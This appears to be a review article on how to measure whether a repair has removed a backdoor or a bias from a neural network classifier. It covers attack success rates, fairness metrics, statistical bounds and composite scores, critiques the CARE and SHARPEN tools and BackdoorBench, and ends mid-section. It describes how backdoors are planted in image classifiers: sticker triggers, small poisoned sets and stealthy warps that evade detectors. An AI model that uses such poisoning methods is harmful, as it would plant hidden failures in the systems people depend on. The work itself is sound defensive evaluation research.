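# Measuring whether a repair has removed a backdoor or a bias from a neural network

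## What the defects are and how a repair is scored

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of facts about a person, to one of a fixed set of classes. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. The trained network can have defects that ordinary testing misses. One is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in the network and that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Another is an unfair bias, a tendency to favour some groups of people over others, which usually comes from the training data and can arise without anyone intending it.

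Retraining a large network from scratch is expensive, so researchers have devised many ways to remove the defect from a trained network while keeping its normal performance. They call these methods purification, mitigation, defence or repair; this report uses "repair" for all of them. The evidence that a repair worked is nearly always a short table with one number for the defect and one for accuracy, before and after. Judging the repair therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers computed those numbers.

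### Two defective networks

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). They took a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied training images of stop signs, put a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on the sign in each copy, and added the copies to the training set with the label "speed limit". They made three such networks, one with a yellow square as the sticker, one with a picture of a bomb and one with a flower. The networks classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images.

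A buyer who tested the flower network on ordinary photographs would therefore have found it slightly better than the honest one. The bomb network was worse than its average accuracy suggests. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the honest network, but good results on the other signs offset most of that drop in the average.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs some way to influence training. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey of repair methods, distinguishes attackers who can only alter the training data from attackers who run the whole training for a client. Altering the data is often enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 altered images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000, and the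 resulting backdoor worked more than 90% of the time.

A network that predicts income can serve as an example of bias. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained one on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If a lender used it, "above $50,000" would be the favourable answer. The rate of favourable answers differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men. The researchers set the limit at 1 point as an illustration and said this was probably too strict for real use. This defect can't be seen in any single prediction, because it exists only in the rates. It also affects ordinary inputs all the time, whereas a backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears.

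### How repairs work and what triggers look like

Most repairs belong to one of four families, and some combine two. Fine-tuning continues training on a small set of clean, correctly labelled data, in the hope that the backdoor fades. Pruning removes the neurons that seem to be responsible for the backdoor, such as those that stay almost inactive on clean images. Unlearning builds an approximation of the trigger and trains the network to give the correct answer when it is present. Editing selected neurons, the approach Sun and colleagues chose for their tool CARE, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the defect and adjusts the weights of only those that contribute most.

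There is no settled way to repair a network. Dunnett and colleagues note that researchers developing two later methods found plain fine-tuning largely ineffective in preliminary experiments. Dunnett and colleagues then ran 16 repair methods through 122,236 experiments, and most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones. In these experiments, the person doing the repair has the network's weights and a little clean data, but no triggered images.

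Tests often reuse the same few triggers. The BadNets trigger is a patch, such as a sticker on a sign or, in small benchmark images, a white square of three by three pixels in one corner. The Blended trigger, from Chen and colleagues, is a second picture, such as Hello Kitty, mixed faintly into the whole image. It is usually mixed in at 20% strength. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), a paper on one of the unlearning methods, describes this strength as visible to the eye and very challenging for every defence.

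*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image slightly and smoothly, as uneven window glass would, without adding anything to it. Human judges took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch and 1.4% of blended images. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes the Input-Aware trigger, in which a second network draws a different pattern for every image. The classifier is trained to ignore a pattern made for another image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried another image's pattern. Neural Cleanse, which searches for one small patch that switches every image to the same class, did not flag these networks because no such patch existed.

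### Attack success rate

The main number for a backdoor is the attack success rate, or ASR. Call the answer that the attacker wants the target class, *t*. Take the test images whose true class is something other than *t*, add the trigger to each of them, and run them through the network. Then

ASR = (number of these images that the network assigns to *t*) ÷ (number of these images)

Dunnett and colleagues leave images that truly belong to *t* out of the ASR, as do Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, which presents the repair tool SHARPEN. Otherwise, correct classifications of those images would count as successful attacks. For example, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class. If the target class is "aeroplane" and every test image carries the trigger, a perfect network with no backdoor will still correctly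 classify the 1,000 aeroplanes as "aeroplane". Including them would give an ASR of 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%. Without them, the ASR is 0 out of 9,000, or 0%.

The size of the error depends on the number of classes. If there are *k* classes of equal size and the network classifies its target-class images correctly, including those images in the count turns a true ASR of *a* into 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*a*. A true ASR of 5% becomes 14.5% with ten classes and just under 6% with a hundred.

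Something like this seems to have affected published figures. *TROJANZOO*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, defines ASR as successful trials divided by total trials and does not mention excluding the target class. One of its attacks attaches an extra module to the network, which overwrites the answer whenever it recognises the trigger. With a faint trigger the module failed, and the attack scored 10.3% on a ten-class dataset and 1.0% on a hundred-class one. A network that ignored the trigger would score almost exactly the same if the count included the target class. The paper does not confirm that it did, so this is an inference.

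Even a correct count rarely gives a clean network an ASR of zero, because clean networks also misclassify some images as *t*. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.65% accuracy for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 without poisoning. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would classify about 0.7% of the non-target images as *t* without any trigger. The trigger can cause further errors by covering part of the picture. In the work of Gu and colleagues, the yellow square cut a clean traffic-sign network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. An ASR of 1% after a repair may therefore mean that a faint backdoor survives or that none does. Running the same triggered images through a control network, trained the same way but without the backdoor, helps show which. *DHBE* (2023), which describes a repair that needs no training data, instead deals with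 ordinary errors by counting only the non-target images that the network classified correctly before the trigger was added.

A low ASR also does not show whether the network now answers correctly. If a repaired traffic-sign network takes the stickered stop sign for a warning sign, its ASR is zero but the car still does not stop. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their correct class. Wu and colleagues call the same quantity robust accuracy and point out that it and the ASR can add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to neither the attacker's class nor the correct one. In their benchmark, this share was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and so many more possible wrong answers. Not every repair paper reports recovery accuracy.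 Dunnett and colleagues criticize the paper on MM-BD, a method that caps the activity of neurons, for not making clear whether triggered images return to their correct class.

Researchers also disagree on how low the ASR must fall for a defence to count as successful. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), on training safely with poisoned data, sets the threshold at 20%, citing earlier work. By that rule, a network passes even if it still misreads one in six stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. The CARE paper reports an ASR below 1%.

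### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the network answers correctly. It has to be measured alongside the ASR because removing a backdoor is trivial if nothing else matters. For example, a traffic-sign network that answers "stop" to everything has an ASR of zero. The SHARPEN paper, by Sun and colleagues, therefore defines a repair as successful if the measure of the defect falls to or below a threshold and clean accuracy drops by no more than a tolerance, with both limits chosen by the researcher.

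Papers also differ in how they express the drop in accuracy. A fall from 90% to 87% is 3 percentage points, or 3.3% of the original accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues' standard network reaches 57.81%, the same 3 points are 5.2% of the original. Dunnett and colleagues use the relative figure for this reason, so readers have to convert their results to compare them with a table in percentage points. Other papers combine the drop and the removal of the defect into one score, which hides the size of each.

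### Fairness measures on one small table

The income network needs different measures, and several exist. The invented counts below describe a test on 100 men and 100 women. Sex is the protected attribute, meaning the feature that the decision should not depend on.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 100 | 100 |
| Truly earn above $50,000 | 40 | 20 |
| – of these, network predicts "above" | 32 | 12 |
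| Truly earn $50,000 or less | 60 | 80 |
| – of these, network predicts "above" | 6 | 16 |
| All predictions of "above" | 38 | 28 |
| Prediction changes if only the recorded sex changes | 4 | 8 |

The network is right about 32 + 54 men and 12 + 64 women, so its clean accuracy is 162 out of 200, or 81%.

The group gap, which many papers call the statistical parity difference, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, regardless of who deserved them. Here it is 38% − 28%, or 10 percentage points. Sun and colleagues applied this measure to their income network.

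The equal opportunity difference compares groups using only the people who truly belong in the favourable class, here those who earn above $50,000. The network correctly identifies 32 of 40 such men (80%) and 12 of 20 such women (60%), so the difference is 20 percentage points.

Equalised odds is a stricter standard. It requires equal rates among the high earners and equal rates of wrongly favourable predictions among everyone else. The wrongly favourable rate is 6 in 60 (10%) for men and 16 in 80 (20%) for women, a difference of 10 points in the women's favour. It is common to report only the larger of the two differences, which is 20 points here. Some authors report the average instead, which is 15 points.

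To find the individual discrimination rate, the tester checks each person separately instead of comparing groups. The tester changes only each person's recorded sex and counts how many predictions change. The prediction changes for 12 of the 200 people, so the rate is 6%.

The same network has scored 10, 20, 20 and 6, and all four figures are correct. The group gap looks small because two kinds of error partly cancel. The network predicts low incomes for many high-earning women and high incomes for many low-earning women. A repair could close the gap by making the network predict high incomes for ten more low-earning women, but this would raise the difference in wrongly favourable predictions from 10 points to 22.5. A network that never receives the sex column automatically scores zero on the individual discrimination rate, but it can still have a large group gap because columns such as occupation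 or working hours often differ between men and women.

Two measures of the same idea can use different scales. Sun and colleagues' SHARPEN paper, like the CARE paper, aims for equal rates of favourable predictions, but it measures departures from equality using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the table above, that divergence is about 0.023 and the group gap is 0.10, but the smaller figure does not mean the network is fairer, because both describe the same predictions.

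### What a finite test can show

If a repaired network sends none of the 9,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class, the attack's true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, or about 0.03% for 9,000 images. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

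That is an impressive bound for a security test, and smaller tests give much weaker ones. Pang and colleagues used 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs for each network, though they averaged over ten networks per setting. No successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of 3%. The bound from a large test also weakens when the results are split by class. Each of the nine non-target classes contributes 1,000 images, and no successes in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%.

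The bound also applies only to one network, one trigger, and images drawn from the same source as the test set. The 9,000 results have no bearing on what would happen if the white square were moved to another corner or replaced with a warp. Testing more images of the same kind would reduce only sampling error. It would not establish how well the repair method works on another network. Dunnett and colleagues ran each setting ten times with different random selections of clean data, which addresses part of that question.

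Fairness tests tend to be much less precise, because a gap is the difference between two uncertain rates, both usually far from zero. The standard error of the group gap is the square root of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the favourable rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. With rates of 38% and 28% and 100 people in each group, the standard error is 6.6 points. The 95% interval extends about 13 points either side of the 10-point gap, from −3 to 23. Because that range includes zero, the evidence is too weak to conclude that the network favours men.

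The equal opportunity difference is less precise, at 20 points, give or take 25, because it is computed from only 40 men and 20 women. Estimating the group gap to within 1 point would take about 17,000 people per group. Distinguishing a gap of 1.30 points from a limit of 1 point would take nearly 190,000 per group at rates like these.

A before-and-after comparison is more precise than these figures suggest if the same people are used in both tests, because only the changed predictions affect the result. If a repair turns five unfavourable predictions for women into favourable ones and changes nothing else, the gap falls from 10 points to 5, and the uncertainty on that fall is about 4 points instead of 13 or more. The tester can then be fairly confident that the repair narrowed the gap, while still having little idea how large the gap is.

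### What the before-and-after table takes for granted

A tester can measure the attack success rate (ASR) only for a trigger they can reproduce, because they have to add it to the test images. For BadNets a white square is enough, but for Input-Aware the tester needs the network the attacker used to generate the trigger patterns. Researchers who plant their own backdoors always have the trigger or the network that generates it, but the owner of a suspect network usually has neither and so can't compute an ASR.

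The tester must also know which wrong answer the trigger produces. Gu and colleagues also built a digit classifier in which the trigger moves every digit up by one, so that a 6 is read as a 7. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time. A tester who took "7" for the target class would count only the sixes, which are one ninth of the non-target images, and would record an ASR of about 11%. Under the 20% rule, the backdoor would count as removed even though it still worked.

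Bias tests similarly assume that the tester knows the groups. Measuring a group gap requires data that record each person's group, and the result covers only the groups the tester chose to compare. A model can have equal rates for men and women but very different rates for older and younger women.

The test data must also resemble the data on which the network will be used. Gu and colleagues pasted their stickers onto the images by computer, scaling them to the size of each sign but not turning them to match its angle. To test the backdoor outside the data set, they put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This suggests that results from pasted stickers can carry over to real ones, but it is only one photograph. A low ASR on pasted stickers after a repair would also need to be checked against photographs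 of real stickers.

Finally, the table describes the network only at the time of the test, and owners keep changing networks afterwards. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network to classify Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. The new network had five classes, none of which was the old speed-limit class, so the original ASR was no longer meaningful. The trigger still lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with 2.5 points for a Swedish network derived from a US network without the backdoor. The experiment shows that planted behaviour can survive a change of task and reappear in a form that the original measure cannot detect. It does not show that a removed backdoor can return, because nobody had tried to repair the network first.

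## CARE and SHARPEN: two repair tools scored on both defects

CARE, the tool Sun and colleagues used on the income network, repairs backdoors and bias with the same procedure. They also judged both repairs by the same rule. The user picks a measure of the defect and sets a threshold, and the network counts as repaired when the measure falls below it. In April 2026 another team published SHARPEN, which works on the same two defects but ranks repairs by a single score that also includes accuracy. Both papers have a first author named Sun, but the teams share no members.

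### How CARE changes a network

CARE measures bias by the group gap. For each answer the network can give, any two groups' rates of that answer may differ by at most ξ, a limit the user chooses. For a backdoor, the ASR must be below ξ.

If a network fails, CARE looks for the neurons responsible. It holds one neuron's output at a fixed value, runs a sample of inputs through the network and averages the unwanted behaviour, then repeats this for every other neuron. For bias, the unwanted behaviour is the difference in the network's output between two people who are identical except in sex, race or age. For a backdoor, it is the strength of the output for the target class. CARE selects the neurons with the largest effect, at most a tenth of the total, and does not change the weights of the others.

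To find new weights for the selected neurons, CARE uses a method called particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate settings of the weights move about in the space of possible values, and each one steers partly towards the best setting it has found so far and partly towards the best that any of the twenty has found. The best setting is the one with the lowest value of

(1 − *α*) × defect + *α* × (1 − accuracy)

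where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much accuracy counts. The search stops when the network meets the threshold, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds. CARE rejects the result if accuracy has dropped by more than 3 percentage points.

On the income network, with sex as the protected attribute and *α* set to 0.8, CARE selected 13 neurons and stopped at the 17th round. The group gap fell from 1.30 points to 0.70, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

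### Six fairness repairs against a 1-point limit

The CARE team trained three small networks on tables of personal data: the income network, one that sorted people into good and bad credit risks, and one that predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit. They made six repairs, each for one protected attribute in one network.

| Network and attribute | Group gap before (points) | Group gap after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
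|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 88% | 85% |
| Income, age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 88% | 86% |
| Income, sex | 1.30 | 0.70 | 88% | 86% |
| Credit, age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit, sex | 5.24 | 3.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Bank, age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 92% | 91% |

The team reports an average fairness improvement of 61.9%. This is the mean of six relative reductions, which range from 28% for sex to 99% for age, both in the credit network. The average gap fell from about 4.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

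The researchers set the limit at 1 point so that every network would fail before the repair. They report that CARE repaired all six, but by that limit it repaired only three. They also mention 5 points as a realistic limit. Under that limit, only the credit and bank networks needed a repair, and all three of those repairs succeeded. The income network's gap between races was 1.19 points after the repair, which is still a defect under the 1-point limit, though the gap was never a defect under the 5-point limit. A claim that a tool "repaired" a network therefore means little unless the threshold is given.

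The accuracy column also needs care. Elsewhere in the paper, the team lists the accuracy loss from the race repair as 3.18 points, which is over CARE's own limit of 3, although rounding may explain the excess. The credit network's perfect accuracy is suspicious because nobody can predict with certainty which of 1,000 borrowers are good risks. The researchers may have tested the network on people from its training data. If so, the unchanged 100% doesn't show that the repair preserved accuracy on new applicants.

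A small group gap seems easy to produce. When the team ran the same search on randomly chosen neurons in the income network, the gap between races fell by 99.5%, compared with 72% for CARE. Accuracy also fell by 14 points, to about 74%. Roughly three quarters of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate and have no gap. On the image networks, using random neurons reduced the ASR by only 6.4% on average. Almost any large disturbance can narrow a group gap, whereas removing a backdoor seems to depend on finding the right neurons. Passing a threshold for ASR is therefore stronger evidence of a targeted repair than passing one for a group gap.

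### Artificial people with independent features

CARE's search minimised the individual discrimination rate, but its results table reports the group gap. On real data, one of these fairness measures can change without the other. CARE measured them on artificial people rather than real ones, drawing the features from a normal distribution and assuming that they are independent of one another.

That assumption ties the two measures together. Let *a* be the share of artificial people for whom the network would predict "above $50,000" if they were men and "below" if they were women, and let *b* be the share for whom the reverse is true. Since sex is independent of everything else, the artificial men and women have the same mix of occupations, ages and working hours. Any difference between the groups' rates must then come from the sex column itself, so that

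group gap = |*a* − *b*|

individual discrimination rate = *a* + *b*

The gap can never be larger than the individual discrimination rate, so a search that pushes the rate towards zero also pushes the gap towards zero. This explains how CARE could lower the gap without directly minimising it.

Because of this assumption, the reported gap leaves out any difference between men and women that arises through other columns, such as occupation and working hours. On CARE's artificial people, a network that ignored the sex column would have a gap of zero, even if its rates for real men and women were very unequal. In the invented table of 200 people, the individual discrimination rate was 6% and the group gap was 10 points. If the tester kept the 200 people's other features but assigned sex independently of those features, the gap could be at most 6 points.

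An advantage of artificial people is that a tester can generate as many as the measurement needs. The census training set has 32,561 people, far fewer than it takes to tell a gap of 1.30 points from a limit of 1. CARE's figures can therefore be precise, but they describe artificial people. A tester would have to run the repaired networks on the original rows to find out how much of the gap between real men and women the repair removed.

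### An attack success rate from a reconstructed trigger

For backdoors, the CARE team trained networks on German traffic signs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The backdoor trigger was a white four-by-four-pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image. CARE reduced the ASR from 98.08% to 0 on the traffic-sign network, from 99.77% to 0.07% on the clothing network, and from over 98% to under 1% on the digit network. Accuracy hardly changed, and on the clothing pictures it rose from 91.36% to 91.99%.

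The researchers did not use the white square to measure these rates. They assumed, realistically, that the person doing the repair would not know the trigger, and they reconstructed one from the network with the method from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). For each class, this method searches for a mask, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern to put there. It minimises

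classification loss + *λ* × size of the mask

The loss is low when the network assigns the altered images to the class under test, and the second term favours small masks. The method adjusts *λ* so that the trigger works on more than 99% of clean images. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, that class is probably the attacker's target.

The CARE team then added the reconstructed trigger to "all images in the testing set", both during the search and for the final score. The search therefore minimised the same number that the results table reports, measured on the same images. With several thousand images, overfitting to them is probably a minor problem. Overfitting to the reconstructed trigger is more serious, because the search only had to disable that pattern.

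It is also unclear whether the team left out images that truly belong to the target class. Their definition of ASR does not mention excluding them, and "all images" suggests that they were kept. But if they were, a sound network would have an ASR of around 10% on the digit and clothing sets, which have ten classes each, and the reported figures are below 1%. Either the team excluded these images without saying so, or the repaired networks misclassified them whenever the trigger was present, which would be a new defect.

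There is reasonable evidence that the planted trigger also stopped working. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues used a square of the same size and in the same position on networks for the same traffic signs and digits. The reconstructed triggers appeared in the same corner as the originals and were nearly as large. After they trained the traffic-sign network to ignore the reconstructed trigger, the planted trigger's ASR fell from 97.40% to 0.14%. Their repair differed from CARE's, though, and the CARE paper does not report this figure for the planted square.

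In the same work, one face-recognition network had a backdoor from another attack, which tunes the trigger to particular neurons. The reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the image from the planted one and less than a tenth its size. After the researchers pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer, the reconstructed trigger worked 10.1% of the time and the planted trigger 87.3%. A tester who had only the reconstructed trigger would have recorded a success under the 20% rule, even though the backdoor still worked on most images.

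A network can also have more than one trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, and one round of reconstruction and repair found and removed only one. After three rounds, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time. Wang, Mei and colleagues observe in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier reconstruction methods fail to detect backdoors whose triggers are not patches, such as a change in the style of the whole image. A low ASR on a reconstructed trigger is therefore good evidence that the backdoor is gone if the trigger is a simple patch, but weak evidence for any other kind of trigger.

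### SHARPEN's tests and CARE's failure on a larger network

Sun and colleagues' SHARPEN also finds suspicious neurons, then changes their weights. To find them, it estimates Shapley values, a measure from game theory that divides credit for a result among contributors according to what each adds on average. SHARPEN runs the same triggered image through the backdoored network and a clean copy, and selects the neurons whose contributions differ most. It then tries batches of small random changes to their weights, scores each one, and gradually concentrates on the kinds that score well.

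SHARPEN needs a clean copy of the network from before the attack. The owner of a suspect network seldom has one, and an owner who did could use it in place of the damaged network. The SHARPEN team had clean copies because they trained each network normally for 100 passes through the data and then planted the backdoor in ten more. The repair also uses images with the real trigger. The reported results therefore describe what SHARPEN can do with far more information than CARE had.

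SHARPEN's measurement is stricter than CARE's. The team used the planted trigger, left out images from the target class, used 1,000 test images for the repair and computed the ASR on the rest. They tested nine backdoored networks, one for each combination of three architectures and three triggers: a BadNets patch, a Blended picture and a WaNet warp.

The SHARPEN researchers give no values for the two limits in their definition of a successful repair, and they don't say which repairs succeeded. CARE's limits require the ASR to end below 1% and accuracy to fall by at most 3 points. Under those limits, SHARPEN's published changes and starting values imply that five of its nine repairs pass. None pass on VGG16, a 16-layer network that here sorts photographs into ten classes. After repair, the blended trigger still works about 13% of the time and the warp trigger about 9%. The patch trigger works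 only 0.15% of the time, but that repair lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

The SHARPEN paper also tests CARE on the same nine networks. On VGG13, which is slightly smaller than VGG16 and classifies CIFAR-10 images, CARE reduced the ASR by about 98% for every trigger. On ResNet18, which classifies traffic signs, the reductions ranged from 83% to 100%. On VGG16, they were 0% for the patch, 1.75% for the blended picture and 0.75% for the warp, which left the backdoors essentially intact. Each repair of VGG16 took CARE about 11 hours, most of it spent locating neurons.

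The researchers offer no explanation. CARE measures neurons one at a time, so it needs more computation on larger networks, and a tenth of a large network still leaves many weights to search. But the SHARPEN team do not report how they set *α* or which layers they let CARE change, whereas CARE's developers had restricted it to the last few layers of their image networks. The result is clear evidence that CARE can fail on networks its developers didn't test, but weaker evidence that it can't work on VGG16 at all, because a rival team chose the settings.

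### Unfairness as a Kullback-Leibler divergence

The SHARPEN team's unfairness measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, works as follows. If *P*(*y*) is the share of one group that receives the answer *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the share of the other group, the divergence is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over all answers *y* of *P*(*y*) × ln[*P*(*y*) ÷ *Q*(*y*)]

It is zero when the shares are equal. For the invented income table, with favourable rates of 38% for men and 28% for women, it is

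0.38 × ln(0.38 ÷ 0.28) + 0.62 × ln(0.62 ÷ 0.72) = 0.116 − 0.093 = 0.023

The measure is not symmetric, so taking the women first gives 0.022. That difference is harmless here, but it matters more that the divergence shrinks proportionally faster than the gap between the groups. Suppose a repair raises the women's rate from 28% to 33%. The gap falls from 10 points to 5, a reduction of 50%, while the divergence falls from 0.023 to 0.0055, a reduction of 76%. For small gaps, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap removes about three quarters of the divergence.

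SHARPEN's average unfairness reduction is 78.05% over five combinations of network and attribute, and CARE's own paper reports 61.9%. These figures can't safely be compared, because SHARPEN's may refer to the divergence. If it does, it corresponds to a reduction of only about 53% in the group gap, though this conversion is rough and the two teams used different networks.

It is unclear whether the 78% figure refers to the divergence. The formal definition compares groups, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers say they focus on individual fairness, and they describe the task as reducing differences between individuals who differ only in a protected attribute. These are separate properties. If changing the recorded sex would help ten people in a hundred and harm another ten, the two groups can still receive favourable answers at equal rates. The divergence would then be zero and the individual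 discrimination rate would be 20%. A reader would have to check the team's code to find out which kind of unfairness fell by 78%.

### Adding removal and accuracy together

To rank the repairs, the SHARPEN team combines the two results in one number:

Score = percentage change in accuracy − percentage change in the defect

The changes are relative to the starting values. A repair that halves the ASR and leaves accuracy unchanged scores 50, and doing nothing scores 0. Since accuracy can rise, the score can exceed 100.

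For ResNet18 with the BadNets patch, for example, the starting ASR was 99.38%. SHARPEN reduced it by 99.94%, to 0.06%, and raised accuracy by 7.02%, for a score of 106.9. INNER, a competing tool, reduced the ASR by 98.63%, to about 1.4%, and raised accuracy by 19.86%, for a score of 118.5. INNER ranks well ahead because of its larger accuracy gain, even though its repaired network responds to the trigger more than twenty times as often as SHARPEN's.

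That gain is impossible. The team reports a starting accuracy of 86.89%, so an increase of 19.86% would bring it to 104.1%, or to 106.75% if the figure means percentage points. The results for AI-Lancet, another tool, have the same problem. It reportedly increased the WaNet trigger's ASR on ResNet18 by 16.31% from a start of 92.82%, which would bring it to 108%. This may be because some tools started from different copies of the networks than the ones in the table of starting values, but the paper does not mention any.

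These errors affect the main result in the abstract, where the team reports that SHARPEN outperforms other tools by up to 10.56% in backdoor removal. That figure is SHARPEN's average score on ResNet18 (104.60) minus INNER's (94.04), which includes the impossible result. Correcting that result would probably increase SHARPEN's lead, since INNER's accuracy can't have risen by more than about 15%. But because the scores are composites, the difference does not mean that SHARPEN removed 10.56% more of any backdoor.

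A simple sum also gives one per cent of accuracy the same weight as one per cent of the defect. In a further test on bias, the researchers replaced SHARPEN's search method with another, called RACOS. It reduced unfairness by 87.40% instead of 78.05%, and lowered accuracy by 3.02% instead of 1.84%. RACOS scores higher on their formula, 84.4 to 76.2, but they recommended the original method as the better trade-off because it preserved more accuracy. That preference is defensible, but it gives accuracy more weight than the formula does.

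### The Defence Effectiveness Rating

Many papers on backdoors use a similar composite, the Defence Effectiveness Rating or DER. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, which presents a form of fine-tuning called FT-SAM. Their formula is

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2

The drops are absolute, so a fall in ASR from 99% to 21% counts as 0.78. The "max" replaces a negative drop with zero, so a repair isn't rewarded for raising accuracy or penalized for raising the ASR. Zhu and colleagues justified this by saying that such increases are rare. The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers often multiply it by 100.

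The DER reverses the ranking of the two repairs in the ResNet18 example, using the same published changes. SHARPEN's rating is 99.7 and INNER's is 99.0, because the DER gives neither repair credit for better accuracy.

The DER has its own blind spots. Zhu and colleagues tested repairs on a CIFAR-10 network with a low-frequency trigger, a smooth pattern spread over the image. The network started with 93.01% accuracy and an ASR of 99.06%. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, left it with 92.05% accuracy and an ASR of 21.32%. The drops are 0.7774 and 0.0096, so

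DER = (0.7774 − 0.0096 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.8839

The researchers also tested ABL, which trains a new network from scratch on the poisoned data while trying to unlearn the suspicious examples. Its ASR was 0.86%, but its accuracy was only 71.68%, giving a DER of 0.8844. The two networks' DERs differ by only 0.0005, but few people choosing a network would consider them interchangeable, because one still responds to the trigger on one image in five and the other gets more than a quarter of ordinary images wrong.

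A repair that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, not 0. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse did not change the accuracy or ASR of several networks, including the one with the low-frequency trigger and one with a WaNet warp, and it received 50.00 for each. It also received 50.00 for an Input-Aware network, although the ASR there rose slightly, from 98.35% to 98.98%.

The highest possible DER depends on the attack's ASR before repair. A repair can reach 100% only if the ASR started at 100%. Zhu and colleagues also used the BadNets variant that moves every class up by one, which started at an ASR of only 74.42% on CIFAR-10, so the highest possible DER was about 87.2%. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 1.03% with almost no loss of accuracy and received a DER of 86.69%. Fine-pruning received a higher score, 88.39%, for a repair that left the attack working on a fifth of the triggered images. On Tiny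 ImageNet, the BadNets variant started at an ASR of 27.81%, so even a perfect repair would have scored under 64%. An average DER over several attacks therefore combines scores with different maximums.

Despite this, the DER has become a standard way to compare methods at a glance. Wu and colleagues use it in BackdoorBench for a colour chart of attacks against defences. Most defences rate highly against BadNets, and many do much worse on Tiny ImageNet. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies the DER to a method that flags suspicious inputs. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the method's average DER was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competitor. Both would look much weaker on a scale that started at zero, such as the drop in ASR minus the drop in accuracy. That difference, which equals twice the DER minus 1, is 0.26 for the new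 method and 0.18 for the competitor.

To make the comparison fair, that method's developers also set its sensitivity to the level that gave the highest DER. An owner without the trigger could not choose the level this way, so they could not count on the same DER.

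## BackdoorBench: measuring the accuracy cost against a never-poisoned model

The composite scores treat a drop in clean accuracy as harm caused by removing the backdoor. Researchers often take their measurements of that drop from BackdoorBench, the standard test bed for backdoor repairs. Wu and colleagues have implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in it and report results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. The pairings cover four image data sets, four network architectures and five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10% of the training images. Anyone can download the networks, and a public leaderboard lists the results.

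The leaderboard's two main columns show the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy after the repair. Readers compare that accuracy with the accuracy before the repair. Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences weaken the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. But both accuracies are measured on the poisoned network, before and after its repair. The benchmark's paper also lists the accuracy of normally trained networks, but Wu and colleagues didn't repair any of them. So if a repair lowers accuracy by one point, a reader can't tell whether the loss comes from removing the backdoor or whether the repair would do the same to any network.

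### The same repair on a never-poisoned twin

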